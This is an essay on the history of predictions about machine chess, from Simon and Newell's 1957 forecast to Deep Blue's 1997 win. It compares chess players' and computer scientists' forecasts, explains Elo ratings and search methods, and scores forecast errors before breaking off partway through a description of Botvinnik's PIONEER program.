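# Chess players and computer scientists as forecasters of machine chess

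## What was predicted, and how can the predictions be scored?

From the 1950s until 1997, chess masters and computer scientists publicly predicted when a machine would beat strong players and the world champion. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, forecast in a 1957 lecture, printed in 1958, that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion". Garry Kasparov, then world champion, told a French magazine in 1989, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" (Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the lecture, and Winter's *Chess and Computers* translates the interview.) IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in May 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline and eight years after Kasparov's interview.

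The people who knew computing made forecasts that were much too early, while the man who knew chess better than anyone was too late. Two quotations are weak evidence about two professions, so testing the pattern requires sorting the forecasters by expertise. Here, "chess players" are people whose main expertise was playing at master level or above, and "computer scientists" are people whose main expertise was computing or AI. "Chess programmers" are the computer scientists who built the programs that competed. A few "dual experts" had professional experience in both fields. Mikhail Botvinnik was a world champion and an electrical engineer who worked on a chess program, David Levy was an international master who wrote about computer chess, and Hans Berliner was a world correspondence chess champion who became a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

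### Ratings and titles

Chess players measure strength by the Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with a player's results. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player stands D points above another, and a win counts 1 and a draw ½, the stronger player's expected score per game is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The international chess federation, FIDE, uses printed tables, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation to them. If a player rated 2600 meets one rated 2400, the rating difference D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and the stronger player's expected score per game, P, is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over six games the stronger player should score about 4.6 points and the weaker about 1.4. A gap of 400 points raises P to 0.91.

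Under the current regulations (FIDE, 2023), a player's rating changes after each game by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 10 for players who have ever reached 2400. If the 2600 player, whose expected score is 0.76, draws, he or she loses 0.26 × 10, or 2.6 points.

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), an article by the builders of the computer Deep Thought, puts the average tournament player's rating at around 1500. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts the informal threshold for a "master" at 2200, and the levels for the two highest titles at 2400 (international master) and 2500 (grandmaster). Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800 and peaked at 2851. Besides the rating, FIDE requires strong tournament results over at least 27 games, at a level of 2600 for a grandmaster and 2450 for an international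 master, and the titles last for life. For a machine, "grandmaster strength" means only a rating or a run of results at that level.

Ratings are awkward to compare because there is more than one scale. Regan notes that FIDE ratings and those of national federations have diverged, and Deep Thought's 1990 rating of 2552 was an American one.

### How a chess program chooses a move

Forecasters based their arguments on how they thought a machine would have to play. In the basic method, the program lists its own legal moves, then every reply to each, and so on down to some depth, where it stops and gives the position a numerical score. Programmers measure depth in plies, a ply being one move by one side. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the paper that laid out this design, Shannon (1950) suggested a rough formula for the score: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight,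 and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for such things as weak pawns and freedom of movement.

The program then works backwards by a rule called minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best move. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

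Most of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found that the first move guarantees +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7. It can abandon the second move immediately, because Black can hold White to −7 or worse there, which is below the +1 White can get from the first move. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, skips only positions that cannot affect the choice, so it never changes the value of the best move. By Hsu and colleagues' figures, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38 without pruning and by about 6 with it. A six-ply search therefore examines some 3 billion positions without pruning and about 47,000 with it.

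Shannon calculated, without the shortcut, that looking ahead three moves by each side meant evaluating about a billion positions. Even a machine that evaluated a million positions a second, a speed he called very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes per move. Human masters examined far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had masters think aloud over a position, and in the case Shannon cites, the master considered 44 positions in all. It was natural to conclude that a good program would need to select a few lines to examine, as a master does.

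This led to the two kinds of program over which the forecasters disagreed. A brute-force program gets its strength mainly from examining very many positions. Shannon called the pure form, which looks at every line to a fixed depth, "type A". A knowledge-based program is meant to examine few positions, chosen by chess judgement. It develops Shannon's "type B", which searches only selected lines. Shannon preferred selection but did not want to copy human players. He thought the strategy should suit the computer, which should calculate more than people do because it was fast and accurate but poor at recognising things.

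Selective programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms put full-width searchers ahead, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Hsu and colleagues report that each additional ply added about 200 rating points. If each ply requires searching six times as many positions, doubling a machine's speed added nearly 80 points. Forecasters could extrapolate this trend with very little judgment about chess. But the gain per ply was not guaranteed to stay constant, and Regan describes an experiment with the machine Belle in which it shrank beyond a depth of seven.

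Many people found the success of brute force hard to accept. In his history of computer chess, in a volume with a *Preface* by Thompson (1990), Tony Marsland calls Belle's play-off win over the program Chaos in 1980 perhaps the best evidence to that date that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. He adds that AI researchers had not readily taken to the idea. The distinction between brute-force and selective programs was not sharp, however. By 1990, according to Hsu and colleagues, almost all the top programs did some selective searching, and Deep Thought looked further ahead in lines where one side had only a single good reply.

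### What the forecasts were about

"Computers will beat humans at chess" can refer to at least six different events, spread over forty years.

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A program reaches the level of an average tournament player | about 1966 | Mac Hack Six, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| A machine reaches master strength | 1983 | Belle, from Bell Laboratories, passes 2200 on the American scale |
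| A machine beats a grandmaster in a tournament | November 1988 | Deep Thought beats Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title |
| A machine wins a tournament-style game from the reigning champion | February 1996 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, who still wins the match 4–2 |
| A machine wins a match from the reigning champion | May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Machine ratings pass all human ratings | 2005–06 | The program Rybka reaches 2902; the human record was 2851 |

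The first date is uncertain because it rests on Hsu and colleagues' estimate of Mac Hack's general level, not on the result of a particular game. The dates of 1988 and 1997 are firm. Regan credits Deep Thought with the first defeat of a grandmaster in regulation play, and Peterson (1997) describes Deep Blue's victory as the first in a match against a reigning champion. Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion* describes the 1996 game as the first that a current champion lost to a computer "in a tournament setting". That qualifier is necessary because Kasparov had already lost to a program called Pentium Genius at a quick-play event in London in 1994, a defeat that The Spectator (1995) described as sensational.

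For the last row, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, where Rybka passed Kasparov's record rating in 2006. Regan cautions that games between computers do not connect to the human rating scale, so the year is approximate, but results against people point to the same period. The computer Hydra scored 5½ out of 6 against the grandmaster Michael Adams in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2 in 2006.

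The last two rows give dates about nine years apart, and either could count as the point when machines surpassed the champion. AI Impacts points out that winning the 1997 match did not by itself mean that Deep Blue had the higher rating.

Forecasts about a game, a match and the title must also be kept separate. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below the champion can expect 1.4 points from six games, which could easily include a win, but needs more than three points to win the match. A machine should therefore win its first game against the champion well before it is the champion's equal, as Deep Blue did. In 1996 it won the opening game but scored only 2 points out of 6, which FIDE's table converts to a performance about 125 points below Kasparov's rating. Even after the second match, Kasparov led 6½–5½ over the twelve games, as ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ*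 points out.

Winning the title depends on who may enter, so Simon and Newell added the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". No machine has ever played for the human title. The sensible substitute is a win over the reigning champion in a match, which is how champions have usually lost the title. A strict reader could still call every forecast about the title untested, including Simon and Newell's, but that would be pedantic.

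Kasparov's 1989 remark shows how easily different prediction targets get confused. An interviewer asked him whether a computer would one day be world champion. He called the idea ridiculous, then said that no machine would ever beat him. That second claim failed in 1994 if it meant any game, in 1996 if it meant a tournament-style game, and in 1997 if it meant a match. His prediction about the title has not failed yet.

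### Scoring a forecast

The basic score is the predicted year minus the year of the event, so it is negative if the forecast was too early and positive if it was too late. Forecasts are dated from when the forecaster first made them in public. Simon and Newell gave their ten-year forecast in a 1957 lecture, so it ran out in 1967. Measured against the 1997 match, their error is −30; counting from the printed version would make it −29. Simon confirmed the year of the lecture decades later in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998).

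Few forecasters named a single year. Some gave a last date ("within ten years"), some a first date ("not before 2000"), and some a range. For all of these, the error is zero if the event fell inside the stated period, and otherwise it is the time between the event and the nearer end of the period. Hsu and colleagues relate that in January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". The grandmaster Larsen lost to a computer that November. Kasparov's forecast was therefore at least twelve years too late, but the exact error is unknown because he gave no date of his own.

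This rule favors vague predictions. Someone who said in 1960 that a machine would beat the champion "before 2100" gets a perfect score of zero for a prediction that says very little, so a zero means little unless the width of the predicted period is reported with it. A prediction that a machine would win "eventually" was correct, but it gets no score because it gave no date.

A forecast of "never" is infinitely late once the event has happened. Any finite figure substituted for it would be invented, and the group's average would then depend on that figure. A count of early and late forecasts can include "never", and so can a median, where it ranks after every dated forecast. It also helps to note how long the forecast stood, which in Kasparov's case was eight years, until the match.

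Average errors can also mislead because they partly depend on when the forecasts were made. A forecast can be too early by at most the number of years between it and the event, but there is no such limit on how late it can be. A forecast of the 1997 match made in 1957 could be at most forty years too early, and one made in 1989 at most eight, while either could be a century too late. It is therefore fairer to compare forecasts from about the same time than to compare an optimist from the 1950s with a sceptic from the 1980s.

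Bets need more care than statements because the terms fix the date. In 1968 Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that he won the bet in 1978. Levy's side can be scored as "not before 1978" and the other side as "by 1978". Both predictions are about a match against Levy, an international master, and not directly about one against the world champion. A bet also doesn't show either side's best guess, because at even odds someone who thinks his chance of winning is 55 per cent and someone who thinks it is 99 per cent would both expect to profit from the same terms.

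Some forecasters predicted the score of a particular match and gave no date. Their error can be measured in game points, which FIDE's table converts into rating differences. Anyone who expected Kasparov to win the 1997 match 4–2, as he had in 1996, was in effect rating him about 125 points above the machine. Over the six games he performed about 57 points below it. That forecast therefore underrated the machine by roughly 180 points, an error in the same direction as predicting too late a date. Converting the 180 points into years would require a figure for how fast machines were improving, which was one of the things the forecasters disagreed about.

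## What did the founders of AI predict?

The earliest forecasters of machine chess gave no dates, so their forecasts can't be scored. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the computer before anyone had built one, discussed chess in his 1945 proposal for an electronic calculator. He thought a machine could fairly easily play a rather bad game, and could probably play "very good chess" if its designers accepted occasional serious mistakes. In his 1950 paper laying out the basic design of a chess program, Claude Shannon hoped for a machine comparable to a good human player, but he gave no date for that or for beating the world champion.

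Simon and Newell did give a date. According to the journal's note to *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon delivered the lecture at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, but both men were responsible for the content. Their ten-year forecast was twenty-nine and a half years too early.

### The evidence in the lecture

The chess prediction was one of four that Simon expected to come true within ten years. The other three were that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about such programs. Simon based all four on recent developments and the speed of research.

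The extracts reprinted by Conversable Economist describe those developments. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. Another, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, found proofs in logic. A computer in Illinois composed counterpoint, a manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors, and one machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers". The only evidence about chess was half a sentence reporting that several computers had been programmed with the rudiments. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few.

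Newell and Simon based their forecast on a general theory of problem solving. They believed that people solve hard problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success, and they thought they had begun to learn how to program such rules. If they were right, a computer could play chess well once it had the right heuristics.

### Why ten years looked reasonable

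The reasoning started from Newell, Shaw and Simon's estimate that a human player considers well under a hundred positions before moving. Even a slow computer can examine a hundred, so the remaining task was to discover the rules of choice and write them down. The logic program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, which suggested that people could do this.

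Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, takes 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. Looking four plies ahead then produces 30⁴, or 810,000, lines in chess and 7⁴, or 2,401, in checkers. A rule that reliably picked out the seven moves worth examining in each chess position would leave no more lines to search than in checkers, which a computer already played quite well.

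Progress also looked quick. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recounted the history in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) to ridicule it, but it explains the optimism rather well. By his account, there was only a survey of the difficulties by Newell in 1955. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that could beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. In 1957 a program by Alex Bernstein's group at IBM played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. If machines had gone from nothing to weak amateur play in two years, allowing them ten more might have seemed generous.

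There were reasons for doubt even then. Two results at the bottom of the scale were little evidence of how hard it would be to reach the top. Newell had written in his 1955 survey that the mechanisms he proposed were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. By November 1957 nobody had found out, because Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program was not finished. When they described it the following year, it was still "not yet fully debugged".

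### Where the inference failed

The rules for choosing which moves to examine turned out to be the hard part. Newell had seen the problem with queen sacrifices. Giving up the queen usually loses, so a program that always examines such moves wastes most of its time. But the sacrifice occasionally wins, and a program that never examines it will miss the win. Newell first proposed that the machine examine queen sacrifices occasionally, at random. Dreyfus replied that it should examine them when the position makes a sacrifice relevant, but no one knew how to specify when that was. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that every known heuristic either excluded some possibly good moves or let the search grow explosively.

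A master's judgment was also hard to put into words that a program could use. Even whether a piece is "in danger" depends on more than whether an enemy piece attacks it. A defender may make the capture unprofitable, or the capture may expose the capturing side to check or a forced mate. Whether a trade is bad also depends on who is ahead and who is attacking. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program ignored such indirect consequences when calculating exchanges. Each refinement of the definition brings in more of the board, and Dreyfus argued that the definitions would eventually become circular, since working out whether there is a forced mate requires knowing which pieces are in danger.

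Alpha-beta pruning, the safe shortcut, needs no chess judgment to be correct, but it saves a lot of work only if the program examines good moves first, which takes some judgment. In Shannon's example of three moves with three replies to each, a program that starts with the +1 move and always tries Black's best reply first needs to examine only five of the nine final positions. If it takes White's moves in the order −7, −6, +1, it must examine all nine.

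The computers were also far too slow to make up for bad selection. Mac Hack in 1966 was rated 1,300 points below Kasparov in 1997. At nearly 80 rating points per doubling of speed, closing that gap required about sixteen doublings, or a 65,000-fold increase. At one doubling every two years, that would take 32 years and put a machine level with Kasparov in 1998. This rough estimate is close to the real date partly by luck, because IBM built special chips for Deep Blue and programs also improved, but the size of the gap is about right. No plausible improvement in hardware would have closed it by 1967.

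Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program never became good. Dreyfus reports that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. In February 1963, Newell, Shaw and Simon said that their program, the Los Alamos program and Bernstein's program all played mediocre chess.

### Was the forecast right except for the date?

The obvious defence of Simon and Newell is that a computer did become the best chess player in the world, only later than they predicted. Sullivan (1997) takes this view in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post written a few months after Deep Blue's win, noting that it took 39 years from 1958 instead of ten.

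This is a fair reading of the prediction, which said that a digital computer would be champion without specifying how. But Simon and Newell expected this within ten years because they thought good heuristics would let a machine play well while examining few positions, as a master does. Such a program would not have had to wait for faster computers. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions, and that method had to wait for roughly the sixteen doublings calculated above. The mistake about the date was therefore largely a consequence of the mistake about the method, so the two can't be judged separately.

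Simon's side can reply that Deep Blue did not search exhaustively either. It scored positions by rules of thumb and followed some lines further than others, which are both heuristics in the broad sense. That deserves partial credit, but it doesn't support the more specific idea that a computer would succeed by choosing as selectively as a master. There had also been an early warning from theorem proving. Dreyfus notes that the logician Hao Wang wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in less than five minutes, while the heuristic program had proved 38.

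Sullivan's nearest match for Simon and Newell's theorem prediction is the 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture by an automated reasoning program. The conjecture, a problem in algebra, had been open since the 1930s. The program did not come up with the conjecture itself, so "discover and prove" is only half satisfied. By that measure, Simon and Newell missed by almost the same margin in mathematics as in chess, so explanations specific to chess, such as the difficulty of defining danger, can't fully account for the misses. Slow hardware and too much faith in a few early successes would affect both fields.

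Simon's publications in the 1960s defended the theory more than the deadline. In 1962 he and Peter Simon reported that a set of simple rules could find mating combinations taken from chess textbooks. The rules considered only sequences in which every attacking move gave check. A player in check has few legal replies, so there are few lines to search, and success in such positions reveals little about ordinary play. Dreyfus accused Simon of giving the impression that the championship forecast was nearly fulfilled, and of keeping quiet about his program's failures. Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, answered that the article was not about chess-playing computers at all, that it mentioned the restriction to checks in four places, and that the frank verdict of "mediocre" followed four months later. Papert is more convincing on the charge of concealment, particularly since Dreyfus himself quotes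 the verdict. But his defence gives no reason to have expected a machine to be champion by 1967.

### What Dreyfus did and did not predict

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT and wrote his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California where Newell, Shaw and Simon had done much of their work. The paper's most quoted sentence on chess is "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus added that the predicted world championship was only two years away.

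Within about a year, Richard Greenblatt and others at MIT had written Mac Hack. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, and its only comment was Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. According to Papert, Dreyfus protested that this misquoted him because he had stated a fact and had not made a prediction. He kept to that position in his later book. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he claimed there that no program available in 1965 could beat an amateur.

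Dreyfus was right about that sentence, which is in the present tense and was a reasonable description of the programs he knew. But the same paper contains forecasts. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and put checkers in one where he expected computers to make progress. He put chess in another, "complex-formal," where the rules are precise but there are too many possibilities to enumerate. He wrote in his summary that "significant developments" in this area would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, of which the brain was the only prototype. He also wrote that the boundary of what machines could do was near.

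He argued that a chess master first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, noticing, say, an undefended rook without checking each piece in turn, and then "counts out" particular moves and replies. Computers could do the counting, he thought, but they had no way to zero in, so the number of lines would overwhelm them. He suggested that a human player with a machine to do the counting would be a formidable opponent.

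Papert pressed Dreyfus on the word "significant". If Mac Hack was a significant development, Dreyfus's theory had already failed. If it was not, because it was no champion, then his boundary lay above the level of most human players, and his warnings of self-delusion lost much of their point. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never considered the size of the computer, and asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. He was right to ask, since the sixteen doublings between Mac Hack and Kasparov's defeat, an increase of about 65,000 times, fall within that range.

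Dreyfus gave his own version of the affair in the 1972 book that became *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992). He called himself a rank amateur and conceded that Mac Hack had beaten him. He also claimed some credit for the program, writing that his exposé had embarrassed AI workers into producing a reasonably competent one. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought he had admitted his loss "a trifle gracelessly". Dreyfus added that Mac Hack had lost all its tournament games over the previous two years and seemed to have reached saturation. He considered this "just what one would expect" given the limits of digital computers.

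Dreyfus had to reconsider after 1976. Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, won the class B section of a tournament with five wins out of five, and in February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against stronger opposition. In an introduction for the 1979 edition, Dreyfus called these results unexpected and impressive. He then made a clearer forecast than any in the 1965 paper. He wrote that without better search heuristics, computers could not look significantly further ahead than their current six or seven plies, and that wherever expertise rests on experience, people could expect to "continue to find some experts who outperform even the most sophisticated programs".

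Faster machines refuted the first claim by searching deeper. The second stood for eighteen years. It has no end date, so for chess it amounts to "never". Dreyfus was a computing sceptic with no special skill at chess, so he belongs to neither main group. He was largely right, though, about the weakness of the heuristic programs. In 1965 he remarked that programs without heuristics had done at least as well wherever anyone had compared the two kinds. He could have concluded that raw search was the promising approach, but he shared Simon's assumption that strong chess required something like a master's selectivity. He disagreed with Simon only about whether a digital computer could have it.

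### How typical was the 1957 forecast?

Others shared Simon and Newell's optimism. Dreyfus quotes a Russian cyberneticist who called the ten-year estimate "conservative", and Fred Gruenberger of RAND, who thought a world-champion program was too modest a goal and wanted one that played better than any human could. At the end of the 1960s, John McCarthy, Donald Michie and Papert were willing to bet money that a computer would soon beat David Levy, though Levy was easier to beat than the world champion.

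This evidence is biased because much of it comes from Dreyfus, a critic who was collecting embarrassing quotations. One is from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who claimed in 1959 that chess machines could match textbook play up to some point in the middle game. Papert looked up the passage and found that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener warned that the machines would then "go very wrong and commit absurdities". The evidence also underrepresents cautious people, who left fewer predictions to quote. Turing and Shannon gave no date for a machine champion, and Dreyfus himself credits Greenblatt, who had the best program of the 1960s, with making no prediction.

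Nobody polled computer scientists in 1957, so their typical forecast is unknown. Probably many leading AI researchers expected rapid progress in chess, but few would have named a year for a machine to win the world title. The 1957 forecast became famous because it had a deadline that anyone could check. Its error of −30 years should not be treated as the profession's average.

Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces the memories of a listener with a chess background, who says he had seen the articles on the RAND program and laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". He tells the story long afterwards and puts the speech in 1956, a year too early, so it is weak evidence of what he thought at the time. If his memory is accurate, he was right to doubt the ten-year forecast, but he gives no forecast of his own.

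## What did grandmasters expect before machines played well?

In the 1960s chess masters disagreed about machines as widely as anyone else. Some thought a computer would play at grandmaster level before the end of the century, and others thought it never would. They had heard some foolish claims. In January 1952 the British master Harry Golombek reported that an engineer in California claimed a 500-pound portable computer was unbeatable at chess. A rival manufacturer offered to bet $1,000 that he could beat the machine over twenty games without using a computer himself. No match took place, and the excuse, quoted by Winter, was that the machine was needed too urgently for the "defence effort".

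Real machines still played badly a decade later. Chessengeria's *Moscow 1963 Grandmaster vs Computer* goes through a game between the M-20, a Soviet computer that executed about 20,000 instructions a second, and David Bronstein, a grandmaster who had drawn a match for the world title in 1951. Bronstein first tried to play without his queen, but gave up when the machine kept exchanging pieces. In a second game, on equal terms, the computer took a bishop and a rook while Bronstein gathered his pieces around its king. The computer moved its king further into the open on its twelfth move and was lost two moves later.

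### The Moscow discussion of 1963

In the same year, Moscow television asked Bronstein and two other grandmasters, Yuri Averbakh and Vasily Smyslov, whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. P. H. Clarke summarized their answers in the *British Chess Magazine* that April, and Winter reprints the passage. The summary is short and second-hand, but it records three leading players' answers to the same question.

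Averbakh thought that in about 35 years, around 1998, scientists would be able to design a machine fit to compete with masters and even grandmasters. Deep Thought beat Larsen in 1988, so his forecast was about ten years too late. If he was answering the question about the world champion, he missed Deep Blue's 1997 match by only one year. The first reading fits Clarke's wording better, since a machine can compete with grandmasters without being able to beat the best of them. Averbakh was much closer than Simon and Newell on either reading.

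Smyslov, world champion in 1957–58 and a trained singer, compared chess with music. He argued that because a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination, a machine could not play better chess than a man. His forecast of "never" held for 34 years, until the match of 1997. Simon, by contrast, had expected computers to succeed at both chess and composing music.

The comparison with music is weak because people judge a piece of music by how it strikes them, so a critic can always say that a machine's composition lacks something. A chess game ends in a result that doesn't depend on how either side found its moves. Smyslov may have been right that people play well by using imagination, but he also needed to show that nothing else could produce good play. In April 2004, after using a computer to go over a game he had considered one of his best and finding one mistake after another, he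 conceded that "the computer can outdo anyone now".

Bronstein expected separate championships for men and machines by 2000. The first world computer championship took place in Stockholm in 1974, well within his forecast period, so his error is zero. However, that period was 37 years long, and his forecast did not cover which champion would be stronger. It was still the best answer to the programme's question, since in 2000 a man held the human title and machines were competing for a separate one.

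### American opinions

The American master I. A. Horowitz and his co-author P. L. Rothenberg wrote in 1963 that a machine would certainly play a highly skillful game one day. They also thought humans would probably keep the world championship "for centuries to come", but only "in the absence of a fantastic superspeed electronic brain".

Horowitz and Rothenberg picked out speed as the deciding factor at a time when Simon and Newell were looking for better rules of choice, and a fantastically fast computer eventually won. Their forecast has no date to score, because they didn't estimate when such a computer would exist. Without that condition, the forecast of two centuries from 1963 would point to 2163, which is 166 years too late.

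Bobby Fischer, who became world champion in 1972, wrote a magazine column for boys. In August 1968 he answered a reader who had asked whether a computer might reach grandmaster strength and possibly become champion. Fischer thought that eventually it could, since this "can't be as hard as getting a man on the moon". He didn't predict a year, but he hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. It happened before he died in 2008.

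Fischer had looked at some evidence. He printed a win by Mac Hack, criticizing the program's early queen move and a misplaced bishop but calling its final attack "very powerful". He called its opponent's play a disgrace to the human race. But his only reason for expecting a machine champion was a comparison with another large engineering project, made eleven months before the moon landing. The comparison gives no timescale, but it assumes that chess is a problem that enough effort would solve, which Smyslov rejected.

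### The former champions in 1975

Max Euwe, world champion from 1935 to 1937, was a professor of mathematics and knew something about computer chess. Berliner's *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* lists him among the people who worked in the 1960s on a European project to make a program play as people do. According to Chessengeria, Euwe thought a machine of master strength was at least 100 to 150 years away. If he said this in the early 1960s, his estimate was about eighty years too late. But Chessengeria gives no source, date or direct quotation, so the figure can't go into a table of scores, though historians could try to trace it.

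There is better evidence of Euwe's view in 1975, when the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* asked the six surviving former champions whether anyone would ever create an electronic grandmaster. Bronstein summarised their answers in a text that appears in a translation of Bronstein and Smolian's *Chess of the Third Millennium* (1978). Botvinnik said yes and Smyslov said no. Euwe admitted, with some regret, that computers were getting stronger, but he avoided a direct answer. Tigran Petrosian was sceptical but didn't rule out further contests between people and machines. Mikhail Tal merely hoped it wouldn't happen, because he thought the public would lose interest in a game without mistakes. Boris Spassky said he was not competent to judge.

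Deep Thought beat Larsen thirteen years later, so one champion was right, one was wrong and four gave no forecast that anyone can score. Spassky's answer is the most sensible of those four. Being skilled at chess helped these men a great deal in judging how strong a grandmaster is, but very little in predicting how fast computers would improve. Levy was more firmly sceptical.

Bronstein expected machines and people to work together. He and Smolian thought that a player who used a computer to check variations would gain at least 500 rating points. Under the Elo formula, that player would score about 95 per cent against an equally good player without a machine. Dreyfus had suggested a similar partnership in 1965. Bronstein and Smolian also wrote that only a machine could become unbeatable, because the number of reasonable positions is huge but limited. They gave no year for when this would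 happen, and they did not expect machines to imitate how living people play in the near future.

### What Botvinnik predicted

Mikhail Botvinnik, who held the world chess title three times between 1948 and 1963, also had a doctorate in engineering. In *Achieving the Aim*, Botvinnik (1981) recalls that as a student he spent three months working out the behavior of a power network by hand, step by step. A professor then pointed out that his basic formula was wrong, and all the work went into the wastepaper basket. By the time he wrote his memoirs, a computer could do such calculations easily.

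Chessprogramming wiki's *Pioneer* dates Botvinnik's idea of a computer grandmaster to 1958. He lectured on it in Berlin in 1960 and published an article, *Men and Machines at the Chessboard*, in 1961. His book on the algorithm of chess came out in Moscow in 1968 and in English in 1970 as *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning*.

A firm date in his own words is hard to find. In an interview that a British magazine quoted in January 1962, he was asked how many years it would take for computer chess to become a serious factor, and he answered only that the time when a machine would begin to play was "not far off". In July 1968 he told an audience of 400 in the city of Vladimir, without saying when it would happen, that successful play by a machine would be almost as important in world history as the discovery of fire. He expected it to make chess enormously popular, because every schoolboy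 would want to know about it.

According to Chessengeria, Botvinnik claimed in the 1960s that a machine of master strength was "a matter of several years at the most". That would have been more than a decade too early, since Belle reached master strength in 1983. But the claim comes from the same unsourced passage as Euwe's estimate of 100 to 150 years. It also fits badly with the 1962 interview, where Botvinnik had the chance to give a number and didn't, so it would be unfair to score him on it.

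Botvinnik was much clearer about whether it would happen. In his memoir, he describes meeting two eminent scientists, Pyotr Kapitsa and Nikolai Semyonov, on a walk in the woods. Kapitsa explained that Botvinnik hoped to create an artificial chess master stronger than any human. Semyonov replied that people could not, even in principle, build an automaton more intelligent than themselves. Botvinnik answered that a really clever person's automaton ought to be more intelligent than its creator.

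### How PIONEER was meant to choose a move

Botvinnik set out to build this machine himself. His program, named PIONEER in 1977, was meant to be fully knowledge-based. He believed that all masters unconsciously use the same general algorithm, or a small set of them. If he could discover that algorithm and write it down, a computer could follow it.

Botvinnik began the design of PIONEER with its goal. The aim in chess is checkmate, but from most positions a program can't search far enough to see it, so checkmate is useless as a guide. Botvinnik concluded that a program needs what he called an inexact goal, which it can reach within a limited number of moves. PIONEER's goal was to win material.

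The program then looked for paths along which pieces could reach their targets. For a king, it used a 15 by 15 table giving the number of moves from the central square to every other square. Chessprogramming wiki gives an example by Boris Stilman, one of the programmers, in which a king has to travel from f6 to h1. The shortest route takes five moves, so the program looks for squares whose distances from f6 and h1 add up to five. The square g5 qualifies because it is one move from f6 and four from h1. Fourteen squares qualify, including f6 and h1 themselves. Botvinnik called a route of this kind a trajectory.

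An attack along a trajectory works only if the opponent can't stop it. The program collected the routes by which enemy pieces could block or capture the attacker, and then the routes by which friendly pieces could hold off those defenders. Botvinnik called the whole network a zone. Suppose a white rook can capture an undefended bishop in two moves. Black has one move in between, so the zone includes any knight that can defend the bishop in one move. The program can ignore a knight that needs two, because it would arrive too late. PIONEER was to consider only moves that played a part in a zone, and to abandon a line as soon as it could no longer reach its goal in time.

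Botvinnik's memoir contrasts a wide, short tree of variations with a narrow, long one. The narrow tree was attractive because it let a program look further ahead with less work. A program that kept only two moves in each position could look fifteen plies ahead and reach about 33,000 final positions (2¹⁵), fewer than the 47,000 in a six-ply brute-force search.

The program then has to keep the right moves. If it wrongly discards the best move in one position out of twenty, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 46 per cent chance (0.95¹⁵) of following the best line for fifteen plies. A brute-force program wastes nearly all its effort, but it doesn't wrongly discard the best move within the depth it searches. Simon and Newell had run into the same problem with their heuristics. Botvinnik knew far more chess than they did, so his project was a good test of whether the problem had been a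 lack of chess knowledge.

### What it achieved

Progress was slow from the start. Vladimir Butenko, the first programmer, had written the routines for trajectories by 1966, but he left in 1970 after Botvinnik introduced zones. Stilman and Alexander Yudin took over in 1972. Stilman later repeated a joke that the work could begin only because Botvinnik, a chess player, did not foresee how hard the programming would be, and Stilman did not foresee how hard the chess would be.

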